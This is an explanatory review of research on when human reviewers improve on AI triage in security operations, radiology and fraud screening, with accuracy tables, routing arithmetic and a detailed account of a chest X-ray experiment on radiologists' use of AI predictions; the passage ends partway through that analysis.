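# Which oversight judgments still favor humans as AI triage improves

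## The claim that human reviewers add context

AI triage uses artificial intelligence to sort cases by urgency or suspicion, so that an organization can close some, act on others and examine the rest more closely. Companies use it on alerts from their security software, hospitals on medical scans, banks on payments that might be fraudulent, and AI developers on the output of other AI systems. In most of these settings, a person still reviews some of the sorted cases and decides whether to accept the software's conclusion, correct it, pass the case to someone more senior or stop an action before it happens. These decisions are *oversight judgments*.

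AI triage exists because people cannot review everything. According to SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a mid-sized organization that receives 4,500 security alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to give each one ten minutes. A vendor sponsored the paper, but the figure is simply 750 hours of work divided into eight-hour shifts. As the software improves, it becomes less clear what the remaining reviewers are for. The usual answer is that they add context, because they understand the patient, the business or the customer in a way the software does not, and so catch its mistakes.

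### How defenders of human review put it

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on security operations centers, the departments that watch an organization's computers for signs of attack. It concludes that the evidence does not yet support leaving security-critical decisions entirely to AI. According to the review, analysts contribute "contextual judgment", creative reasoning about attackers, ethical accountability, and recognition of threats unlike anything in the AI's training data. For contextual judgment it cites a single study, which it also cites for the finding that analysts and their managers disagree about priorities and tools. That finding does not show that analysts' context makes triage more accurate.

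In medicine, the chair of the board at the American College of Radiology makes a version of this claim in a 2026 column. The chair describes a "human margin", the part of the work where a radiologist's judgment makes the decisive difference and which no model or group of models can do alone, however sophisticated. It includes clinical judgment, handling uncertainty, accountability for the recommendation, and communication that doctors and patients trust. The claim that no model can do this work alone is a prediction about every future model, and the column offers no measurements to support it. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Seth reports that some health system leaders think AI could already replace large parts of radiology if regulations allowed. Seth rejects that view, arguing that AI does not yet replicate judgment.

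In finance, Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) make a more modest version of this claim. They argue in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* that AI's main value against fraud lies in spotting uncertainty early and slowing risky payments down, "to earn time for human judgment on the small subset of cases that matter". Their argument doesn't require the bank employee to judge transactions better than the model, as long as the employee has fifteen spare minutes to make a phone call and learn something new.

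### Four things that "context" can mean

A piece by Addepar, which sells software to wealth managers, shows how easily the word "context" can cover different ideas. Addepar first notes that "performance" can mean several kinds of investment return, and that an AI may recognize the word without having a firm's own definition. It then calls humans "the accountability layer", because AI agents cannot answer to regulators or clients. Addepar's customers give the AI their definitions by entering them into the software, but they cannot make it accountable that way.

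*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) traces differences between human and AI decisions to unequal information and unequal ability to process it. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) adds differences in objectives. Both papers study how well people and machines predict or decide, so they say little about who has the authority to act on the answer. Authority is therefore a fourth meaning of "context", separate from missing facts, different errors and preferences.

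The most familiar kind of context is facts that the AI lacks. An AI that reads X-rays works from the pixels, as Hemmer and colleagues note, while the radiologist may also have the medical record or have spoken to the patient. In security, many alerts are what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) calls benign triggers, in which a detection rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organization, such as a server change planned last week. Only a check of local circumstances can settle this. The advantage belongs to whoever has the information, so it shrinks when an engineer connects the change calendar or the patient record to the AI. The ACR column asks vendors to make record and imaging systems work together, which would give the AI some of the context that only humans now bring. But connecting systems cannot supply a fact that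 nobody has recorded, or one that comes into existence only when an employee calls the customer. The AI can also have information that the human lacks, as in Hemmer and colleagues' example of a driving assistance system with laser sensors that the driver has no access to.

Two reviewers with identical information can still make different mistakes. A person may reason about causes where a model relies on statistical patterns, and the model may pick up small variations in an image that a person misses. Connecting the model to more data doesn't remove this difference, though a better model might. How much a human reviewer adds depends on which cases each gets wrong, and even an experienced reviewer adds little if the same scans mislead both. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the human's,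 so that one tends to be right where the other is wrong, a decision maker can construct strategies that guarantee an improvement.

Preferences concern what the decision is meant to achieve. Rastogi and colleagues describe a lender who weighs the risk of default but also wants to keep a relationship with the client. Two banks could agree on the exact chance that a loan will default and still decide differently without either making an error. So the AI can't be right or wrong about a preference until somebody has stated it.

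Software can learn some preferences from past decisions. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, built a system for a large company's security department in which a language model writes its own triage instructions by studying 100 alerts that analysts have already handled. For one type of alert, concerning stolen Windows credentials, the instructions raised agreement with the analysts from 21.7% to 90.7%. On 150 later alerts of the same type, agreement was only 53.7%, about the same as without instructions (54.7%). But the system still escalated every alert that the analysts had escalated, compared with 82.7% without the instructions. This matched the company's view that a missed attack is far worse than a wasted investigation. The system followed this priority because Chen and colleagues had imposed it, by rejecting any set of instructions that missed a single threat among the 100 original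 alerts.

Authority is the right to put a decision into effect and the duty to answer for it. Jagtiani and colleagues suggest that a bank give its chief compliance officer a veto over any automation that involves customers' money. The veto would hold even if the officer were a worse judge of fraud than the model. Where the law requires a human decision, using a more accurate machine does not satisfy that requirement. Arguments based on this authority may well be good, but accuracy figures are not evidence for or against them.

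### Three workflows

In a security operations center, detection software compares network activity with rules and raises an alert when something matches. A first-tier analyst checks the logs, the importance of the affected machine, reports on known attackers and the history of similar alerts, then either closes the alert or escalates it to a second tier for investigation. AI can suppress or rank alerts before the analyst sees them, or do the first investigation itself and recommend an outcome. It is hard to know whether these decisions are right. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large center where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, and when an alert is wrongly closed, the attack behind it may surface months later or never. In practice, evaluations often treat the analysts' own decisions as correct. Chen and colleagues say that their labels reflect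 one company's assets and tolerance for risk, so their tests measure agreement with analysts and could never show an AI doing better than them.

Radiology has a clearer structure, at least in breast screening. In many programs, two radiologists read every mammogram, usually alongside earlier images, and each decides whether the woman should come back for further tests. In some programs the second reader can see the first reader's conclusion. When they disagree, a third reader or a consensus meeting decides, which is called *arbitration*. An AI may set the reading order, decide which scans need two readers, or replace one of the readers. If the program recalls a woman, further imaging and sometimes a biopsy show within weeks whether she has cancer. If it does not recall her, nobody takes a biopsy, so a missed cancer is discovered only through symptoms or at the next screening round, often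 years later.

In fraud review, a model scores each payment before the money moves. The bank approves payments with low scores, refuses those with very high scores and sends the rest to analysts. The payments company i2c works roughly this way, with software responding to high-risk events and analysts taking the gray areas, according to PYMNTS's *Hybrid AI-Human Models Sharpen Fraud Response*. The analyst sees the amount, the recipient, the customer's usual behavior and perhaps an AI-written summary. Under the procedure that Jagtiani and colleagues propose, staff must also call the requester on a number already on file, never the one in the suspicious message, before releasing a flagged payment. They imagine a regional bank with 800 alerts a day, about 90% of them false alarms, where an AI assistant halves the number needing manual review and cuts the time for each from 15 minutes to 9. That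 would reduce daily review from 200 hours to 60, though this is a target and not a measured result. Customers report many of the frauds that get through, so the bank eventually learns of many payments it wrongly approved. It may never learn whether a refused payment was fraudulent, because no money moved and an honest customer may simply pay another way.

### Human alone, AI alone, and both together

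To find out whether reviewers improve accuracy, a study needs to measure people alone, the AI alone, and the two together on comparable cases. *Complementarity* means that the combination outperforms either one alone. Hemmer and colleagues point out that researchers have often shown human-AI teams outperforming people without checking whether the teams also outperformed the AI, and that in the vast majority of cases where that comparison exists, they did not. A meta-analysis cited in *ComplLLM* (2026) found that, on average, teams do worse than the better of their two members.

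*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) brings together seven clinical studies that recorded clinicians' initial unaided diagnoses, the AI's answers, and the clinicians' final decisions after seeing those answers. The figures are the percentage of correct judgments.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
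| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73 | 83 | 78 |
| Endoscopy: small-bowel inflammation | 78 | 81 | 80 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 |

In all seven studies, clinicians with AI were more accurate than clinicians alone. They were more accurate than the AI alone in only three, and in all three the clinicians had started out at least as accurate as the AI. With the ECG system, doctors' accuracy rose seven points, but the AI alone scored four points higher still. A hospital that only compared its doctors before and after would have credited the gain to teamwork, when it came from the AI and the doctors' final decisions reduced it. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are few studies and five of the seven used simulated AI systems.

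A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes are being made, so triage needs two measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of true problems that a reviewer or system flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it correctly passes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks. A program that passed every alert would be 98% accurate but catch no attacks. An AI flags 18 of the 20 attacks and passes 931 of the 980 harmless alerts, for a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Most of its flags (49 of 67) are still false alarms, because harmless alerts are so common. An analyst working alone flags 14 attacks and passes 882 harmless alerts, or 70% and 90%. Together they flag 17 and pass 921, or 85% and 94%. The pair does better than the analyst alone on both measures, but worse than the AI alone.

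The pair flagged 17 attacks because the analyst made two opposite mistakes. Working alone, the analyst would have caught one of the two attacks that the AI missed, but saw the verdict "harmless" on the screen and closed the alert. This is *over-reliance*, which means accepting AI advice that the person should have rejected. The analyst also dismissed one attack that the AI had correctly flagged. Without the over-reliance, the pair would have flagged 18, the same number as the AI.

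Measuring over-reliance requires knowing what the reviewer would have decided unaided, so the clinical studies asked for a diagnosis before showing the AI's. A live queue that shows the AI's verdict from the start doesn't record that unaided decision. Under-reliance can also be the larger problem. In the ECG study, the doctor was initially right and the AI wrong in 83 judgments, and doctors gave up the correct answer in 12 of them. In the 173 judgments where the AI was right and the doctor initially wrong, doctors kept the wrong answer 102 times.

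## When a human judgment can improve on a more accurate AI

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still be right in some cases where the AI is wrong, as the doctors in the ECG study sometimes were. How much this helps depends on how many such cases there are and whether anyone can identify them before learning the true answer.

### Opportunity and override risk

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same cases without seeing the other's answers. The *opportunity*, Ω, is the share of cases where only the person is right. The *override risk*, R, is the share where only the AI is right.

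Ω = Pr(human right, AI wrong)

R = Pr(human wrong, AI right)

The notation comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI and small groups of paid raters answered the same 3,957 questions. The AI answered 65.3% correctly and the raters 62.5%. Ω was 12.7% and R was 15.5%.

*Routing* means using a rule to decide, case by case, whether to take the person's answer or the AI's. A perfect router takes the right answer whenever either of them has it, so it fails only when both are wrong. The AI's accuracy already includes the cases where both are right and the cases where only the AI is right. Adding the cases where only the person is right gives the perfect router's accuracy:

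perfect router = AI accuracy + Ω = human accuracy + R

With these figures, both sums come to 78.0%. The router's gain over the better of its two sources is this total minus the higher accuracy, which equals the smaller of the two shares, min(Ω, R), or 12.7 points here. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the smaller share is Ω. Ω counts only cases that the AI gets wrong, so it can't exceed the AI's error rate. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a router can gain at most one point over it, however good the reviewer is.

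A real router also makes mistakes. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy, plus the Ω cases and minus the R cases that it gives to the person. So it improves on the AI only if it gives the person more Ω cases than R cases.

Ω also shrinks when people and AI fail on the same cases. The raters were right on only 36.7% of the questions that the AI got wrong. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have been right on 62.5% of those questions, and Ω would have been 21.7 points.

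### What a better AI leaves over

Suppose the AI improves while the people are still right on 62.5% of all cases and on 36.7% of the AI's errors. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of cases.

| AI accuracy | Opportunity (Ω) | Override risk (R) | Perfect router | R cases per Ω case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65.3 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 78.0 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 3.7 | 31.2 | 93.7 | 8.5 |
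| 98 | 0.7 | 36.2 | 98.7 | 49 |

The possible gain from human judgment shrinks from 12.7 points to 0.7, and the cases where it would help become harder to identify. When the AI is 98% accurate, a router that gave cases to the person at random would spoil about 49 correct answers for every error it fixed.

Holding the 36.7% fixed is an assumption, and the true figure could be lower or higher. It would fall if a better AI first stopped making the mistakes that people easily notice, leaving errors that are hard for everyone. It could rise if most of the remaining errors came from facts the AI never received, such as a planned server change, because a reviewer who knows those facts might correct nearly all of them. But even a reviewer who corrected every error of a 98% accurate AI would raise accuracy by only two percentage points.

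A small improvement can still be worth pursuing. Across a million cases, 0.7 points is about 7,300 corrected errors. Accuracy also counts every error equally, but few organizations would consider all errors equally bad. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts that include 20 real attacks, the AI misses two attacks, one of which the analyst would have caught. If the company investigates every alert that either the AI or the analyst flags, it catches 19 attacks instead of 18, but it also gets between 49 and 98 extra false alarms, depending on how many false alarms the two have in common. Accuracy falls, but at ten minutes per alert the extra work takes at most about 16 hours, which is worthwhile if the missed attack would have shut the company down for a week.

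### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A router needs some signal of whether the human or the AI is right, and the usual one is the AI's confidence. Confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the AI is right, so that 90% of answers with 90% confidence are correct. They *discriminate* if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones.

An AI's confidence scores can be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If a 98% accurate AI reports 98% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use the scores to find likely errors because they are all the same. Another AI might report 60% confidence whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, but a router could use its scores to find every error.

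AUROC, the standard measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Shi and colleagues measured 0.73 and 0.68 for the stated confidence of two AI models, and 0.64 for the level of agreement among human raters. Rescaling the scores without changing their order can improve calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged. Calibration is still useful for weighing how serious an error would be against how likely it is, or for putting a person's confidence and an AI's on the same scale.

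When errors are rare, routing cases by confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.73 catches few errors per case reviewed. Suppose an AI handles a million cases with 98% accuracy, and its confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. To catch half of its 20,000 errors, the router would have to send people about 200,000 cases, and the AI would already be right on 95% of them. Using human answers for those cases would raise accuracy only if people were right on more than 95% of them. Reviewers can therefore improve on an AI that is more accurate overall, as long as they are more accurate than it is on the cases they receive.

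### Combining two opinions

Routing keeps one answer and discards the other. Someone who uses both as evidence can sometimes reach the right decision when neither answer alone would lead to it, which even a perfect router cannot do. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of their judgments is available, a flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. A hospital that treats patients only when the chance exceeds 50% would therefore treat a patient only if both flagged them.

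The calculation assumes that the AI and the doctor make errors independently. If both reacted to the same harmless shadow on the X-ray, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who took the agreement as confirmation would be far too confident. Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect* and cite experimental evidence for it, including a study of radiologists.

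Their main theorem separates the value of good advice from the harm of using it badly. It applies to common measures of loss, such as squared error:

improvement from AI advice = value of the new information − penalty for imperfect use

The first term is what an ideal decision maker would gain from the advice, given what the person already knew. The second term measures how far the person's decisions fall short of the ideal ones. If the second term is larger, the person would have done better without the advice, even though it contained useful information.

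Amin and colleagues then model someone who always treats the AI's advice as independent. The result depends on the overlap (the share of the AI's information that the person already has) and on the precision of each source (one divided by the variance of its errors). The following figures assume that the person's own information is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. With an overlap of 45%, advice from even a weak AI helps, and the person and AI together do better than either alone until the AI is about 1.5 times as precise as the person. With an overlap of 67%, the advice does harm until the AI is about 0.7 times as precise as the person, and once the AI is 1.1 times as precise, the AI alone does better than the pair. Above 75%, the pair does not do best at any level of AI capability.

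In this model, a sufficiently capable AI always does better alone, but only because of the penalty. A person who combined their own judgment with the AI's answer perfectly would never make that answer worse. So the model supports removing reviewers only if they cannot learn to discount what they and the AI have in common.

A more capable AI does not necessarily have more overlap with what the person knows. Amin and colleagues show that if the AI draws more facts from the same pool, the proportion the person already knows stays roughly constant. Overlap changes when the AI gains access to new kinds of data or when people change what they look at. For example, an analyst who phones the customer has much less overlap with the AI than one who rereads the logs it has just read. The results are theoretical and assume normally distributed information and a single kind of human error. Amin and colleagues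 leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

Comparing accuracy cannot show whether experts have information that the AI lacks, because experts can have such information and still be less accurate if they use the rest badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that can detect it. The test uses pairs of patients whose recorded data are identical, where the doctor admitted one to the hospital and sent the other home. If doctors know nothing relevant beyond the record, swapping the two decisions should be as likely to help as to hurt. The test randomly swaps decisions within many such pairs, repeats this 1,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones. If they almost never do, the doctors were using information outside the record.

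Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals often assess these patients' risk with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which is calculated from nine characteristics such as blood pressure and hemoglobin. An admission counted as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. A discharge counted as wrong if the patient died or returned to the hospital within 30 days.

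The doctors admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, with a sensitivity of 98% against the doctors' 99%. Yet among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed one in 2. A result like that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. So although the doctors were less accurate than the cutoff, they knew something that the score did not include. That may have been whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out and the hospital's records may not contain.

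The result has limits. In 956 of the 1,000 pairs, swapping didn't change the number of errors, so the evidence of the doctors' extra knowledge comes from a small minority of cases. The test also compares the doctors with any algorithm that uses those nine characteristics, and a modern AI that reads the whole medical record might have the information about blood thinners. The method doesn't account for the fact that hospitalization can itself change what happens to a patient. And even if experts have extra information, someone still has to find a way to use it.

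With images or long documents, no two cases are identical, so there are no exact pairs to swap. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead group cases that "look the same" to predictive algorithms and use human judgment to tell them apart. They found this could improve predictions on particular cases that they could identify in advance, even where algorithms did better on average. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) defines such groups relative to the models feasible for the task. An expert's contribution can therefore disappear when a better kind of model becomes feasible, even if that model receives the same data.

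Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much the extra information is worth. They calculate how much better an ideal decision maker, who already makes the best possible use of the AI's predictions, would do after also seeing the human's judgments. The same calculation can measure what the AI's predictions add to the human's judgments. They tried it on chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the true answer. The radiologists' written reports added information to the predictions of each of five AI models, and each model's predictions added information to the reports.

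In a second example, about fake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, while unaided people's judgments contained about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so they left most of the information in those predictions unused.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether extra information helps in practice by asking 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two equally accurate AIs. One AI used two house features that the researchers had disguised so participants couldn't interpret them. It reduced participants' average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other AI. With explanations that highlighted where the AI had information that people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 points for the first AI and 5.3 for the other. Because the researchers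 built the difference in information into the experiment, the results show that the measure can work, but not how common such differences are in real workplaces.

### What the pooled experiments found

The best-known summary of how people and AI perform together, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences are given as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

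The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

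One research team ran experiments with an AI that was 73% accurate on several tasks. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. There may still have been plenty of room to improve on the AI in the hotel task. If people's errors had been independent of the AI's, a system that chose the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 88% on the hotel reviews and 95% on the birds.

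These experiments mostly predate the wide use of generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. A later estimate by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gives no sign that the losses are disappearing as AI improves, although the 2022–2023 result could have meant that they were. It uses 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, and almost none of these studies were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals of the two analyses overlap, so the loss has not clearly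 grown either.

Results were better in experiments that divided the work, for example by giving people and AI different subtasks. This is only a correlation, and the studies differ in many other ways. But it fits the theory, since a sensible division gives each side the parts it is more likely to get right. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned subtasks in advance, too few to settle the question.

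Pooled medical results can show the same pattern. For detecting fractures on CT scans, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports a sensitivity of 83% for unaided readers, 88% for readers with AI and 89% for AI alone, with specificity between 92% and 93% for all three. Only three studies tested readers with AI, and the three averages come from different sets of studies, so the one-point difference between readers with AI and AI alone means little. Still, AI alone achieved most of the improvement over unaided readers.

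*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that experiments like these underestimate what people can do. It found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without such feedback, participants have little chance to discover when the AI tends to be wrong. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

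If Berger and colleagues are right, reviewers in many triage jobs will have trouble learning because they discover many of their mistakes late or never. An organization could give them faster feedback by adding cases with known answers to the queue, but it would need to know the answers to cases hard enough to fool the AI.

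## An experiment that gave radiologists information the AI lacked

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether context helps reviewers of chest X-rays by providing it in some cases and withholding it in others. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. For each patient, the radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. The researchers first released the study in 2023 and revised it in August 2026.

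The history consisted of the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes contained only the word "trauma", while others described the patient's symptoms and listed suspected problems. This information can help when an image is ambiguous. For example, a white patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is most likely pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

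The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several findings, using only the image. The radiologists knew this from the instructions, and a quiz tested whether they had understood. They also saw 50 X-rays with the AI's predictions before they started.

For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of each finding and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (something other than air filling part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart or the central chest.

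### Three designs and one standard

Agarwal and colleagues used three versions of the experiment because each has a different weakness. In Design 1, each of 159 radiologists read 60 patients, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. Memory of an earlier reading therefore couldn't affect the results, but the design doesn't show how the same radiologist would have judged the same patient with different information.

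In Design 2, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read X-rays of 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. That gap seems to have been long enough, since AI predictions from the first session had no detectable influence on answers in the second. In Design 3, 35 radiologists read X-rays of 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. This order prevented memories of the AI's predictions from affecting the readings without AI, although a second look at an X-ray might change a radiologist's answer even without the AI. The three designs gave similar results.

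Deciding who was right was harder, because most chest findings have no definitive test and patients usually get further tests only if somebody already suspects a problem. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. They measured accuracy as agreement with this panel, counting a finding as present if the average of the five specialists' probabilities was above 50%.

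### History helped a little and AI predictions did not

The AI's predictions separated patients with a finding from those without it with an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used earlier for confidence scores. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with the estimate of a radiologist who had seen the history reached 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists' estimates therefore added information, although the 0.03 improvement could have come from the history or from reading the image differently.

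Agarwal and colleagues calculated the gap between each radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, counted as 0% or 100%. A radiologist who estimates 30% for a finding that the panel considers absent has a gap of 30 points. With only the X-ray, the average gap was 22.6 points. Adding the patient's history reduced it by 0.9 points, or 4.0%, and helped about as much when the radiologist also had the AI's predictions. The predictions raised the gap by 0.3 points, which is within the range of chance.

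The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to its own, which should have helped most of them, since it was more accurate than they were. But the predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the AI gave a finding less than a 20% chance, seeing the prediction brought radiologists closer to the panel. When it gave a chance between about 20% and 60%, they ended up further away. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

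If the radiologists had used the predictions perfectly, their assessments would not have ended up further from the panel's in any of these groups, so they must have made a systematic mistake in combining the predictions with their own judgment.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues describe the mistake with a formula for how a radiologist's estimate changes:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds before

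Odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the AI would be to make this prediction if the finding were present than if it were absent. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so *b* and *d* are the weights on the AI's evidence and on the radiologist's own. An ideal reasoner would set both to 1 and count only what the AI adds to what they already know.

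*Automation neglect* means giving the AI's evidence too little weight compared with one's own (*b* smaller than *d*). The opposite is automation bias. *Signal dependence neglect* means ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and one's own. It is a more general form of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe.

A radiologist who weights their own evidence correctly and only underweights the AI's will adjust their assessment too little, but in the right direction, so the AI can't make their decisions worse on average. Ignoring the overlap can make those decisions worse. The best-fitting version of the formula included both mistakes, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88.

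Suppose 15% of patients have airspace opacity. A radiologist considers a missed finding twice as bad as a false alarm, as the median radiologist in the study did, so she recommends follow-up if the probability of opacity is above 33%. She sees a faint shadow and estimates 25%, which is right given the evidence, so she correctly decides against follow-up.

Then she sees that the AI's prediction is 50%, based entirely on the same shadow. She has already taken the shadow into account, so her estimate should stay at 25%. But compared with the 15% base rate, a prediction of 50% looks like strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 5.7. If she treated it as independent and gave it full weight, she would multiply her odds of 1 to 3 by 5.7 and arrive at 65%. With the weights from the study, the calculation is:

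0.26 × ln(5.7) + 0.88 × ln(1/3) = 0.45 − 0.97 = −0.52

This corresponds to a probability of 37%, so she now recommends follow-up, changing a correct decision to a wrong one. She gave the AI little weight, which reduced the error from counting the shadow twice but didn't eliminate it.

Ignoring the overlap can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose another radiologist sees an obvious shadow and estimates 70%, and the AI's prediction is 40%. He becomes more confident because 40% is well above the base rate. But if the AI usually gives much higher scores to shadows this obvious, 40% is a reason for doubt. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings, the AI's prediction would move a radiologist's estimate one way if they ignored the overlap and the other way if they allowed for it. In those readings, the AI's predictions widened the gap with the panel by 4.2 points,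 while an ideal reasoner would have used them to narrow it by 8.5 points.

The evidence for double-counting is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. In one check, Agarwal and colleagues rescaled the radiologists' unaided estimates to match how often the findings were present. This made the weights almost equal (*b* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.64), but the version with double-counting still fitted best. The researchers had preregistered the main outcomes but not this part of the analysis.

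### Dividing the cases between radiologists and AI

If radiologists misuse the AI's predictions, hiding the predictions may be better. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the best rule for using the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing, and varied the cost of missing a finding.

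For airspace opacity, the AI decides almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists decide more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI still decides the other 49% even when the cost of radiologists' time hardly matters. In most of these cases, it confidently predicts that the finding is absent. Seeing that prediction helps radiologists, but the AI alone is still closer to the panel. Compared with sending every case to an unaided radiologist, the most accurate split makes less costly errors and saves $4.90 per case.

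If radiologists combined the evidence correctly and a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI alone would decide only 21% of cases, and radiologists who could see its predictions would decide the rest. So the case for separating radiologists from the AI depends on their error in combining the evidence, which training or a better display might correct, though the study tested neither.

The calculation also treats each finding separately, but a radiologist who opens an X-ray to check one finding looks at the whole image. The savings would therefore be smaller if the same patient were sent to a radiologist for different findings.

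In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) found a different split when they reanalyzed part of the data in November 2026. Using the Design 1 readings without clinical history, they trained a small neural network to choose among the same three options. The network could use features of the X-ray as well as the AI's prediction. They trained it on 259 patients and tested it on the other 65, with two findings per patient, for a total of 130 decisions. With no penalty for using radiologists' time, the network assigned 69 cases to radiologists with AI, 43 to radiologists alone and 18 to the AI alone.

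This seems to contradict the conclusion that radiologists should rarely see the AI's predictions. The scores below are 100 minus the average gap with the panel.

| Finding | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Score of this split | Score if AI decides everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airspace opacity | 4 | 39 | 22 | 79.5 | 69.7 |
| Heart or central chest | 14 | 4 | 47 | 76.8 | 76.8 |

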